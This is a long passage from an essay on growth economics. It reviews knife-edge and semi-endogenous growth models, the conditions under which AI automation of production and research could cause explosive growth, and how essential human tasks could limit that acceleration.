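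The theory about which kind of invention firms prefer is hard to test against real inventions, because economists disagree about how to classify some of them, such as the computer. Acemoglu suggests that electricity, plastics and computers augmented labour by creating new tasks and products for workers, while the Bessemer process for making steel augmented capital. But Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, point out that much of the literature counts better computers as capital-augmenting.

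The theory itself has also drawn objections. In *Comment on Acemoglu "Labor- and Capital-augmenting technical change"*, Li, Bental and Tang call the article a classic but allege that it contains substantial mathematical errors. Schlicht argues that theories of this kind require the set of possible inventions to stay the same for decades or even centuries, which he finds less believable than simply assuming labour-augmenting progress.

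Acemoglu similarly acknowledges in his 2000 version that steady growth of any kind, including purely labour-augmenting balanced growth, would be impossible if new inventions did not eventually build on old ones in exact proportion. The theory explains why steady progress would augment labour, but it assumes the conditions that make progress steady.

### Where the constant rate comes from

Every model of steady exponential growth contains an equation in which some quantity grows in proportion to its own size. *Growth and Ideas* (Jones, 2004) classifies growth models by that quantity. In Solow's model it is technology, *A*, because Solow assumed that d*A*/d*t* = *gA*.

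Paul Romer tried to explain technical progress in a 1990 paper by treating ideas as something that researchers produce. Jones writes the production of ideas in a general form:

d*A*/d*t* = ν × *L*ₐ^λ × *A*^φ

- *A* is the stock of ideas that researchers have discovered so far.
- *L*ₐ is the number of researchers.
- ν (nu) is a constant that sets how productive research is overall.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, doubling their number doubles the flow of new ideas. If λ is 0.5, it raises the flow by only 41 percent, because researchers duplicate one another's work.
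- φ (phi) measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if past discoveries make research easier and negative if people find the easy ideas first.

Romer's model sets φ = 1 and λ = 1. Dividing both sides by *A* then gives a growth rate of ν*L*ₐ, so a constant number of researchers produces a constant rate of growth. If φ is even slightly below 1, the growth rate falls as ideas accumulate, and if φ is slightly above 1, the growth rate rises and the model predicts infinite output in a finite time. Economists call the requirement that φ equal exactly 1 a knife-edge condition.

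φ has to equal exactly 1 only if growth is to stay constant for ever. If φ is 0.95 and growth starts at 2 percent, growth is still about 1.8 percent after the stock of ideas has risen tenfold, which takes more than a century. If φ is 0.5, growth falls to 0.6 percent after the same tenfold rise. So if the number of researchers had been constant, a century of growth data would not have been enough to distinguish φ = 1 from φ = 0.95.

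But Jones found that the number of scientists and engineers doing research in France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States rose more than eightfold between 1950 and 1993. If US growth was 2 percent in 1950, Romer's equation implies at least 16 percent by 1993, and actual growth was far lower.

Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, used this evidence to argue for a modified model in which φ is below 1. Dividing the general equation by *A* gives the growth rate of ideas:

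growth of *A* = ν × *L*ₐ^λ / *A*^(1−φ)

For this to be constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows at a rate *n*, the top grows at λ*n*. If ideas grow at a rate *g*, the bottom grows at (1 − φ)*g*. Setting the two equal gives

*g* = λ*n*/(1 − φ)

When ideas augment labour as in the Solow model, this is also the growth rate of output per person. The number of researchers cannot grow faster than the population for ever, so *n* must eventually equal population growth. Economists call the model semi-endogenous because growth comes from research that people choose to do, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which research policy barely affects. William Nordhaus derived the same link between population growth and long-run economic growth in 1969 and called it a "peculiar result".

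Unlike Solow's model, this one contains a force that pulls the growth rate back to a particular value. If ideas accumulate too quickly, *A*^(1−φ) outgrows the research effort and progress slows. But the pull is weak. If λ is 1 and the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year, a small excess over the long-run growth rate takes about 70 years to halve. The long-run rate is λ*n*/(1 − φ), which may differ from the rate of the past century.

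As a rough calculation, if λ is 1 and ideas grew by 2 percent a year while the number of researchers rose eightfold in 43 years, or about 5 percent a year, the formula gives a φ of about −1.4. If growth in the number of researchers then fell to 1 percent a year and stayed there, the same formula would give long-run growth of 0.4 percent a year, compared with the earlier 2 percent.

Several economists tried to preserve the idea that more research can permanently raise growth. In their models, the variety of products increases with population, so a larger research workforce is spread over more products and research per product does not rise. Jones objects that this requires two exact conditions where Romer needed one. The number of products must rise in proportion to population, and φ must equal 1 for each product. If the number of products rises more slowly than population, growth accelerates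 as in Romer's model. If it rises faster, an increase in research no longer raises growth permanently.

Jones proposes testing any model of this type by asking whether doubling the stock of whatever is supposed to drive growth would also double the yearly addition to it. Doubling physical capital does not double output, so at a given saving rate it doesn't double investment. Someone who already knows twice as much probably doesn't learn twice as much from ten hours of study a week. Jones sees little reason to think that doubling the stock of ideas doubles the flow of new ones. But twice as many people will have twice as many children if their behaviour stays the same, so Jones considers population the least objectionable place to assume that yearly additions are exactly proportional to the stock.

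This makes population growth proportional to population, but the proportion can change. If people have fewer children, as they have in most rich countries, the long-run growth rate in the formula falls. The semi-endogenous model replaces an unexplained constant in technology with an assumption about birth rates, which is an improvement because demographers can check it.

### Steady growth from changes that offset one another

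An economy can also grow steadily for a long time without being on a balanced growth path. Jones's *Growth and Ideas* reports an accounting exercise that attributes only about 20 percent of postwar US growth to population growth in the countries that produce new ideas. It attributes the other 80 percent, in roughly equal parts, to more education and a rising share of the workforce in research. Neither can rise forever, because people can't spend their whole lives in school and not everyone can be a researcher.

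In the Solow model, a temporary source of growth can look permanent. For example, technology in the earlier economy might improve by only 1 percent a year, while the saving rate starts at 24 percent and rises by 2 percent of itself each year, to 24.5 percent, then 25 percent and so on. If the capital-output ratio starts at 2.4, output per worker grows by exactly 2 percent a year for about 70 years, until people would have to save everything they produce. Once the saving rate stops rising, growth falls back towards 1 percent.

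In this example, an economist watching the other Kaldor facts would see signs that growth was going to slow, because the capital-output ratio climbs from 2.4 to 10 and the return on capital falls from 14 to 3 percent. Rising research intensity, by contrast, raises growth through technology, so capital grows as fast as output, and all of Kaldor's ratios can stay steady until the share of people in research stops rising.

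Jones, in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, adds better allocation of workers and other resources to the list of temporary sources of growth, and concludes that US growth has exceeded its long-run rate for more than 50 years. It is unclear when these sources might run out. Jones notes in *Growth and Ideas* that researchers are still a small fraction of the workforce, and that China and India could supply many more.

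Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu describe a different kind of balance in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change* (2024). In their model, technical progress takes place in machines, which seems to conflict with Uzawa's theorem. Machines get better at the tasks they already do, and they also take over tasks from workers. The elasticity of substitution is below 1, so better machines lower capital's share of income, while automation raises it. Jones and Liu call these opposing effects a "tug of war".

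In the earlier example, doubling the productivity of machines cut capital's share from a third to a fifth. Suppose machines do half of all tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If firms respond to the better machines by automating about another 9 percent of all tasks, capital's share returns to a third.

The result is consistent with Uzawa's theorem. Automation spreads the capital stock over more tasks, which has the same effect on total output as making capital less productive. Better machines have the opposite effect, and the two can cancel. Automation also concentrates workers on fewer tasks, so the same workforce gets more of each remaining task done. This is labour-augmenting progress for the economy as a whole, even if individual workers have not become better at any task.

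Jones and Tonetti provide some evidence that these forces have been large. They estimate that since 1950, machines in the US private business sector have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. They also calculate that 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950. The exact figures deserve caution because they depend on when firms automated each task, which Jones and Tonetti established by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call heroic.

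If growth did depend so heavily on automation, firms had to keep finding new tasks to automate at a suitable pace for growth to stay steady. The two forces can balance in the model, but a change in the pace of either could upset that balance. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth is stable in the past and then slowly accelerates.

Offsetting changes can even keep a model on a balanced path while measured growth slows. In the model economy of Herrendorf and colleagues, productivity growth slows in consumer goods and services but not in investment goods. The quantity of consumption then grows more slowly, but its price rises faster, so consumption remains a constant share of total spending. Total output therefore still grows at a constant rate when measured in units of investment goods.

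National statisticians instead weight each quantity's growth by its share of spending. If investment is 24 percent of spending and both sectors grow by 2 percent, GDP grows by 2 percent. If consumption growth later slows to 1 percent, GDP growth falls to about 1.2 percent, although output measured in units of investment goods still grows by 2 percent.

The likely cause of the slowdown in consumption is the shift towards services. As people get richer, more of the workforce moves into services such as care and teaching, where productivity rises slowly. Herrendorf and colleagues cite research which found that this shift noticeably held back US productivity in the past but will probably matter less in future. A modeller can therefore use a model with a balanced growth path and still expect the growth rate in the official statistics to fall.

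### Why a good fit to the past leaves the future open

In each of these models, growth is steady if a particular condition holds, such as technology improving at a constant rate, the number of researchers growing at a constant rate, or automation keeping pace with better machines. When economists observe steady growth, they can infer that some such condition roughly held at the time, but not which one it was or that it will continue to hold.

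Steady growth in the past counts against the original version of Romer's model, but models that fit the past equally well can predict different growth in the future. A Solow model with technology growing by 2 percent a year fits the second half of the twentieth century about as well as a semi-endogenous model in which φ is −1.4 and the number of researchers grows by 5 percent a year. If growth in the number of researchers drops to 1 percent a year, the Solow model still gives 2 percent growth, but growth in the semi-endogenous model eventually falls to 0.4 percent.

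To judge which forecast is better, it would help to know more about the conditions behind growth, such as how many people will go into research, how hard new ideas are becoming to find, and which tasks firms will be able to automate. More years of GDP data from the period when research was expanding rapidly would be less useful and would not settle the question.

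## How the same models can produce explosive growth

Capital has diminishing returns in the Solow model because investment can add machines but not workers. If machines could do everything that workers do, investment would add to both inputs. Growth could then be many times faster than 2 percent, with the model's other assumptions unchanged.

### The input that investment cannot increase

Trammell and Korinek review this argument in the 2025 revision of their survey. It has three premises:

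1. Production needs labour, and people cannot get more labour by reinvesting output.
2. At some cost, people can build machines that do all the work humans do.
3. Doubling every input doubles output.

If these are true, an economy with enough such machines can double its output by doubling its capital, so capital no longer has diminishing returns.

The first premise describes every economy so far. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, treat it as the reason AI could cause explosive growth when electricity, cars and computers did not. Those inventions made workers more productive, but investing in them did not produce more workers. Erdil and Besiroglu don't expect fusion power to cause explosive growth either, however cheap it becomes. The second premise is a claim about technology, and no growth model can establish it. The third is the usual assumption of constant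 returns to scale, which fails in practice if an input such as land is fixed.

In the simplest version, machines and workers each produce goods without any help from the other:

*Y* = *AK* + *BL*

*A* is what a machine produces in a year as a multiple of its price, and *B* is what a worker produces. As machines multiply, the workers' contribution becomes negligible, labour's share of income falls towards zero, and output grows at *sA* − δ. With the saving rate of 24 percent and the wear of 5 percent from the Solow example, growth depends on *A* as follows:

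| Yearly output of a machine, as a multiple of its price | Long-run growth of output |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3% |
| 2/3 | 11% |
| 1 | 19% |
| 1.5 | 31% |

All four economies grow forever without any technical progress. But ending diminishing returns doesn't by itself make growth fast. If a machine produced less than about a fifth of its price each year, machines would wear out faster than the economy replaced them. If *A* improves, the growth rate keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with a population of robots that doubles one year and triples the next.

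Machines can be imperfect substitutes for workers, as long as the elasticity of substitution is above 1. Suppose the two start out equally important and firms keep adding machines while the workforce stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, output per machine falls towards a quarter of its initial level, so investment stays profitable if machines were productive enough to begin with. With an elasticity of 0.5, output per machine falls towards zero.

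Explosive growth could even leave labour's share of income unchanged. If machines can build more machines without human help, but making consumer goods still takes both machines and people, combined in a Cobb-Douglas function, consumption grows at α times the growth rate of capital. If α is a third and capital grows by 30 percent a year, consumption grows by 10 percent a year, and workers in the consumer-goods sector still receive two-thirds of its income. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends on an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1.

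### A break that the growth figures would not foreshadow

Machines that can replace workers could exist for a long time before anyone wants to buy them. Trammell and Korinek show this with a small change to the Solow model:

*Y* = *A* × (*zK*)^α × (*L* + θ(1 − *z*)*K*)^(1−α)

*A* is again total factor productivity, and *z* is the fraction of capital that firms use as ordinary equipment. The rest is robots, each of which does one person's work. One unit of output buys θ robots, so a robot costs 1/θ units of output.

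A firm with 1/θ to spend can buy either a robot or ordinary equipment. The robot saves a year's wages, (1 − α)*Y*/*L*. The equipment earns the return on capital, α*Y*/*K*, for each unit spent. The robot is the better purchase once

*K*/*L* > (1/θ) × α/(1 − α)

With α at a third, firms start buying robots when capital per worker passes half the price of a robot.

Suppose capital per worker is $200,000 and the other figures match the Solow example, so that output per worker is about $66,700, the wage is $44,400 and the gross return on capital is 11.1 percent. A robot costs $4 million, so the threshold is $2 million of capital per worker, ten times the current amount. Spending $4 million on ordinary equipment brings in $444,000 a year, while a robot saves only $44,400 in wages. Nobody buys a robot, so *z* equals 1 and the formula is the ordinary Cobb-Douglas function.

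Output, capital and wages per worker then grow by 2 percent a year for about 115 years, and the economy satisfies the Kaldor facts throughout. When the wage reaches $444,000, firms begin to buy robots. Capital no longer has diminishing returns, labour's share starts falling towards zero, and growth starts to accelerate. None of the model's parameters has changed, including the rate of productivity growth, the price of robots and the fraction of income that people save.

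But growth rises gradually after the threshold. With the saving rate, wear and workforce growth of the Solow example, labour's share takes about 33 years to fall from two-thirds to a half. Growth in output per worker takes about 75 years to rise from 2 to 4 percent, and roughly 125 years to reach 10 percent. Wages rise by 1.3 percent a year instead of 2, because every worker now competes with a robot whose price is fixed. Economists would therefore notice the fall in labour's share decades before growth looked unusual.

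GDP statistics contain no information about θ while nobody is buying robots. The relevant evidence for predicting such a break is the price of a machine that can do a person's job relative to that person's wage.

Trammell and Korinek conclude that if people can build such machines at any price, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. This requires wages to keep rising. If growth fades so quickly that income levels off at 2.7 times today's level, as in the earlier example of stagnation, the economy never reaches a threshold of ten times today's level.

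### Machines that keep getting cheaper

If the price of a robot falls by 10 percent a year while everything else stays the same, the economy reaches the threshold after 18 years instead of 115. Growth in output per worker is about 7 percent ten years after that, more than 15 percent after twenty years, and more than 30 percent within thirty years. Wages fall by about 2 percent a year, because the robots competing with workers get cheaper faster than productivity rises. The falling price of robots makes this break fast, since crossing the threshold by itself changed very little for decades.

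The economist Hanson had worked out a model of this kind by 2001, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. At first, computers are expensive and do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people. People still do most jobs, and better computers make them more productive, so wages rise. Later, computers do most jobs, and further improvements can push wages down. Erdil and Besiroglu report that in Hanson's calculation growth rises from 4.3 percent a year to roughly the rate at which computing capacity improves, which Hanson put at 40 percent.

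William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015, also starts from the rapid improvement of computers. In his theory, the outcome depends mainly on how easily information can replace conventional inputs. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, the economy spends a growing share of its income on the input that is improving fastest, and total growth moves towards that input's growth rate. This is the "supply-side singularity". If the elasticity is below 1, that share shrinks as computing gets cheaper, and the slower inputs hold growth back.

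For example, suppose computing and software earn 5 percent of income, and their quantity grows 20 percentage points a year faster than that of other inputs. With an elasticity of substitution of 2, their share reaches 50 percent in about 30 years, and by then they add at least 10 points a year to growth. With an elasticity of 0.8, their share halves in about 14 years. The elasticity therefore determines whether computing comes to dominate the economy or becomes a trivial part of it. Nordhaus's tests suggested that a singularity was not near.

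The elasticity of substitution that economists measure today may not determine whether growth becomes explosive. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), tasks can be strong complements, so that a shortage of one holds back output. Growth still becomes explosive because capital gradually becomes able to do each task.

### Land and energy

The obvious objection to premise 3 is that some inputs would remain fixed even if machines did all the work. Trammell and Korinek call the fixed input land for short. If land receives a constant share of income and everything else receives the share *a*, output grows at the pace of technical progress plus *a* times the growth of the other inputs. After full automation, people can accumulate all those other inputs. On a balanced growth path they grow as fast as output, so

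growth = *g* + *a* × growth, which gives growth = *g*/(1 − *a*)

where *g* is the growth of total factor productivity.

Today capital is the only accumulable input, and its share of income is about 33 percent. With *g* at 1.33 percent and a constant workforce, the formula gives the familiar growth rate of 2 percent. Natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income, so full automation could raise the accumulable share to 95 percent. Growth would then be 27 percent, about thirteen times the current rate, with no change in the pace of technical progress. The new rate would also be constant, so the economy would move from one balanced growth path to another.

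Reaching the new path could take a long time. If the accumulable share jumped to 95 percent overnight but the economy still produced output worth a third of its capital each year, output would at first grow by about 4 percent a year. Growth would take nearly 70 years to reach 12 percent. The transition would be much quicker if the new machines were far more productive than today's.

Aghion and colleagues derive the same formula without land, from a model by Joseph Zeira in which automation raises capital's share. They point out that firms have been automating tasks since the Industrial Revolution, so capital's share and the growth rate should both have been rising since then, but neither rose for most of the twentieth century. The formula therefore describes gradual automation poorly. This is weaker evidence against using it for full automation, when no task would depend on workers.

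Another problem is that the formula assumes land's share stays at 5 percent however scarce land becomes. If the elasticity of substitution between natural resources and other inputs is 0.5, a tenfold increase in those inputs raises the resource share to 34 percent, and output can never exceed 20 times its starting level unless people learn to use resources more efficiently. Trammell and Korinek doubt that such a limit will constrain growth in the foreseeable future, because the resource share is not noticeably rising.

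Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that output could grow roughly a hundredfold before land or energy stopped it, even with no gain in efficiency. At 30 percent a year, that would take about 18 years. Buildings and other urban land cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. Sunlight brings in 1,000 to 5,000 times as much energy as people use, depending on which of the two papers' figures one takes.

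These figures count against the claim that physical limits rule out explosive growth, but they don't show that an economy could expand its power supply or mines fast enough for such growth. Trammell and Korinek note that the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs is usually well below 1 over short periods and rises over longer ones. The low short-run elasticity would matter most in a very fast expansion, so energy could slow growth long before the economy used up the available sunlight.

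### Saving and the cost of an artificial worker

Self-replicating machines lead to fast growth only if people invest enough of what the machines produce. Automation could lower the saving rate, for instance if much of the capital belongs to retired people who are spending their savings. It could also raise the rate, because people who live off capital tend to save more than people who live off wages.

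Trammell and Korinek argue that a fall in saving cannot prevent acceleration if the return on capital keeps rising. In the standard theory of saving, consumption grows at

(return on capital − impatience)/η

where η measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to rising consumption. With impatience of 2 percent a year and η equal to 2, a net return of 6 percent gives growth of 2 percent, and a net return of 62 percent gives growth of 30 percent. The argument fails only if η rises fast enough and without limit as people get richer, so that even enormous returns can't persuade them to wait.

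Erdil and Besiroglu put a price on the artificial workers themselves. They assume that matching a human brain takes about 10^15 computations per second, which gives a cost of about $15,000 per worker at the hardware prices they used. They then let an economy divide its investment between such workers and ordinary capital, with no technical progress at all. Output grows by more than 30 percent a year if

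cost per worker ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

where *s* is the saving rate. At $15,000, the economy has to save 20 percent of its output, which is normal for a rich Western country. If investment takes a few years to turn into working capital, growth is only slightly slower.

The result depends heavily on the cost of an artificial worker. If the brain's work takes 10^16 computations per second, each worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Hardware prices have been halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold higher cost would mean a delay of eight or nine years. Robot bodies may be a longer-lasting obstacle. Erdil and Besiroglu leave them out of the calculation, but mention that a state-of-the-art industrial robot costs around $100,000. If every artificial worker needed one, the required saving rate would be 83 percent.

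Factories, power stations and chip plants also take time to build. Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, which grew by around 10 percent a year for long periods and about 15 percent at its fastest. Explosive growth would require double that, with AI helping to build. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a blog post written in response, objects that China was catching up from a low base. It compares the two cases to accelerating a car from 0 to 60 miles per hour in four seconds and accelerating it from 60 to 600. I think this is a good objection, because China could copy factories and power grids that already existed elsewhere, while an economy at the frontier would have to design many of its own.

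The same post argues that people could not consume so much, and that profits would collapse if owners spent all their income on more capital. The calculations above don't require owners to do this. With a saving rate of 24 percent, people consume the other 76 percent of output, so consumption grows as fast as output. It is fair to question whether people would want to consume 30 percent more each year, which the standard models assume.

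### Automating research

In the cases so far, technical progress has continued at its usual pace or come only from cheaper machines. If machines also do research, higher output pays for more research, which raises output further. Whether this loop accelerates growth depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

In the semi-endogenous model, each 1 percent increase in research effort eventually raises productivity by λ/(1 − φ) percent. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated this ratio at about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole, so doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent.

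Suppose machines do all the research, and productivity rises by 1 percent. If capital's share is a third, the capital stock eventually rises by 1.5 percent, because higher output leads to more investment. Research effort also rises by 1.5 percent, which raises productivity by a further 0.48 percent. Each round of the loop is about half the size of the one before, so it dies out. If machines also do almost all production and capital's share is 95 percent, the first 1 percent leads to 20 percent more capital and 6.4 percent more productivity. The loop then accelerates. In general, it accelerates if

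λ/(1 − φ) + accumulable share > 1

With an estimate of 0.32 for the first term, the accumulable share has to be above 0.68. A fixed supply of land would therefore not hold growth at 27 percent if research were automated too, since 0.95 and 0.32 add up to more than 1.

This condition partly answers the complaint in the Foundation for American Innovation's post that explosive growth depends on returns to capital being exactly constant, since any accumulable share above 0.68 would be enough. The post's author replies that the 0.32 comes from past research by people, and expects it to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply. If it did, growth would keep accelerating only if the accumulable share were almost exactly 1, and the complaint would apply again. With a share of 0.95, growth would then stop accelerating, but the fixed-land formula shows it could still be very fast.

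Automating research alone would do much less for long-run growth. With a ratio of about a third and a population growing by 1 percent a year, Trammell and Korinek's model gives long-run growth of 0.5 percent instead of 0.33. But automating research could give growth a large temporary boost. They estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers if AI software were as efficient as the brain. That is about the number of people doing research worldwide, and the stock of chips was doubling about every ten months. At that rate, the number of virtual researchers would grow 64-fold in five years. An equal rise in total research effort would eventually make the economy about four times as productive. It would also speed up the arrival of machines that could automate everything else.

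The returns to research may be much higher in AI than in the economy as a whole. Trammell and Korinek report a ratio of about 5 for semiconductors, assuming chipmakers gained nothing from research in other industries. For AI software, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson found that the computing power needed for a given capability has halved roughly every year, faster than the number of researchers has grown, which implies a ratio above 1. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so software could improve ever faster without new chips.

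*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines such sectors in a single model in which research in each sector makes research in others more productive. Growth becomes explosive if this technological feedback and the economic feedback from higher output are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas. A sector whose growth would die out by itself can therefore accelerate with feedback from the rest of the economy. If each doubling of research effort brings only 0.8 of a doubling in software quality, each round of improvement is smaller than the last, and software stops improving after a gain of about 32-fold. But if each doubling of software also raises output enough to fund 30 percent more doublings of research effort, each round is 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04 times as large as the last, and growth accelerates.

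In a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found that growth goes to infinity within six years if AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. They add that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, which is a large condition. The forecast also assumes that the returns to research measured when people did the work will stay the same when machines do it.

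*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves for future work estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration when economic feedback is included, and measuring the returns to research away from a balanced growth path. The second gap is a particular problem because explosive growth would, by definition, take place away from a balanced growth path.

### What could slow the research loop

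Ten million virtual researchers are useful only if they can work on different things at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, objects that standard models assume they always can. In these models, enough researchers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. In practice, engineers have to find improvements, install them and test them, and some of these steps must wait for others. If a project takes ten months and two of those months are spent on steps that must happen in order, adding researchers can make it at most five times faster.

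Tools such as accurate simulators, faster chips and better ways of coordinating AI agents can raise this limit. The outcome depends on how quickly they improve. If they keep up with the growth in research effort, the explosion happens as in the conventional models. If they improve more slowly but still outpace technology in general, it happens later. If they only keep pace with ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. Trammell still thinks an explosion is probable, but notes that hardly anyone has studied how quickly these tools improve. Evidence that AI software has improved faster than its research inputs is therefore not enough to predict an explosion.

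Computing power and data are further limits. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as for running the researchers, so adding virtual researchers doesn't help much if they all share the same limited supply of chips. Data may depend on the size of the economy if AI has to learn from people and machines doing real work. Farboodi and colleagues model this and find that with a fixed stock of capital, automation is slow in the long run. The share of tasks left to workers falls as a power of time, so it might halve in ten years, take another twenty to halve again, and then another forty. But if people can accumulate capital in the model, growth becomes infinite in finite time, even if extra data has steeply diminishing returns.

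Commercial incentives also limit growth, because a company profits from an invention only until a competitor makes a better one. If inventions keep arriving faster, each earns money for a shorter time, and companies lose the incentive to pay for research. Trammell and Korinek note that some growth models produce steady growth for this reason even though capital is the only input to research. In those models a shortage of researchers doesn't limit growth, so automation might not raise the growth rate at all.

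By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research. Davidson and colleagues say the companies increasingly use AI to speed up AI research. So the first part of the loop existed, but people still directed much of the work, and AI had not taken over the whole process of producing its successors.

### How likely Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth is

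In a review first published in September 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, the difficulty of making AI reliable and the possibility that humans will keep doing some tasks. They judged each objection unlikely or very unlikely to block explosive growth. They concluded that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" if AI can do nearly all the work in the economy. They called any probability below 20 percent unreasonably low, but warned against high confidence that it will happen.

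Their judgement on fixed inputs shows how rough such estimates are. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the early agricultural era, and they count one major new bottleneck in that time, the slow growth of population. Extrapolating from that single case gives a 40 percent chance that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up tenfold. They then lower this figure because land, energy and capital seem to leave plenty of room for faster growth.

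Elsewhere in the review, they give about even odds that both AI will automate most work this century and explosive growth will follow. This joint estimate matches the conditional one only if automation is almost certain. Their arguments support only the conditional estimate, since they refer readers to other work for the case that such AI will arrive.

They take explosive growth seriously mainly because so many different growth models predict it after full automation. I would give this agreement less weight than they do. The models differ in how they explain technical progress, but nearly all assume that AI can replace workers at a reasonable cost and that output then rises roughly in proportion to the inputs people can accumulate. If either assumption is wrong, most of the models will be wrong too.

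## Why essential human tasks could make an acceleration slow

In these models, growth is fastest once machines have taken over almost all work. Before that point, output could rise surprisingly little even if machines were extraordinarily good at most tasks, because the tasks that people still do slowly would limit total output. Economists call these tasks weak links.

### How weak links limit output

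Task-based models treat production as a set of tasks, each of which either people or machines can do. Jones and Tonetti combine the tasks like this, leaving aside differences in their importance:

*Y* = (*Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + *Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on are the quantities of the tasks, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between them. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and total output cannot exceed the quantity of the scarcest task.

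With an elasticity of one half, the formula becomes much simpler:

1/*Y* = 1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + …

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, including 2 hours of software work. If software work became instantaneous, the job would take 98 hours, and the economy could do 100/98 times as many jobs, a gain of about 2 percent. In general, if the tasks that earn a share *s* of income become infinitely productive, output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2 percent richer. Output would double if half of all tasks by value became infinitely productive, and would rise tenfold if 90 percent did.

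For other elasticities below 1, the factor is (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ)). The result changes enormously as the elasticity approaches 1:

| Share of income earned by the infinitely productive tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 33% (roughly, all cognitive work) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 38 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 | 1 billion |

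At an elasticity of exactly 1, infinite productivity in even the smallest task would make output infinite.

These figures hold the quantity of all the other tasks fixed, so they leave out the gain from moving the people and machines that used to do the automated work to the remaining tasks. If they moved and were equally useful there, automating a third of the economy at an elasticity of one half would multiply output by 2.25 instead of 1.5.

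Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity between tasks at 0.3 in their March 2026 draft, the bottom of the 0.3 to 0.7 range already given for capital and labour. The elasticity between tasks should be lower than the one between capital and labour, because firms can also respond to prices by moving whole tasks from workers to machines.

They also point to computers, whose share of US business income fell from about 4.3 percent at the end of the 1990s to 3.0 percent, even though a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as it did in the 1970s. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as expected with an elasticity below 1. But this share also depends on how quickly computers take over new tasks. If a technology took over many tasks at once, its share of income could grow even with an elasticity of 0.3.

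### Spending shifts to what stays expensive

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described a related problem in services. Playing a string quartet takes as many players and minutes as it did two centuries ago. The players' pay still has to keep up with wages elsewhere, or they would take other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. If people don't cut back much on a service as its relative price rises, it takes a growing share of their spending. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

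Essential human tasks can slow growth because GDP statistics weight the growth of each part of the economy by its share of spending. Suppose automated tasks account for 90 percent of income and their quantity grows by 10 percent a year, while the quantity of human tasks grows by 0.5 percent. Total output at first grows by about 9 percent a year. If the elasticity of substitution between automated and human tasks is one half, the automated share falls to 50 percent after 24 years, and growth falls to about 5 percent. After another 24 years, the automated share is 10 percent and growth is about 1.5 percent, even though the quantity of automated tasks still grows by 10 percent a year.

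People in this economy do become much richer, because output rises more than elevenfold in those 48 years. But growth fades unless firms keep automating more tasks.

### Measuring past automation

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much of past US growth came from this process. They used official data on output, capital and labour in the private business sector from 1950 to 2023, and similar data for agriculture, computers, motor vehicles, retail trade and software.

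The data do not include the share of tasks that machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list 100 or more essential tasks in each sector that people could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and today. They then asked it to estimate how far firms had automated each task by each decade. The estimated automated share for private business was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, firms automated 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

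The calculation for private business then runs as follows:

1. Labour-augmenting productivity, which Jones and Tonetti infer from output per worker and labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 percent a year.
2. Some of this came from workers concentrating on fewer tasks as machines took over the others. This effect equals the automation rate divided by 1 − σ, which is 1.7/0.7, or about 2.4 percent a year.
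3. That leaves −0.1 percent a year for people getting better at their tasks and for every other source of productivity growth.
4. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year, so faster improvement in machines has to account for about 1.3 points. It affects only the tasks that machines do, which earned 35 percent of income. Dividing 1.3 by 0.35 implies that machines improved more than 3.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

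The statistics show that people have hardly improved because they count education separately. Jones and Tonetti suggest comparing a graduate today with one from 1950, both writing an essay or inverting a matrix without a computer. Today's graduate is probably not much better at either task.

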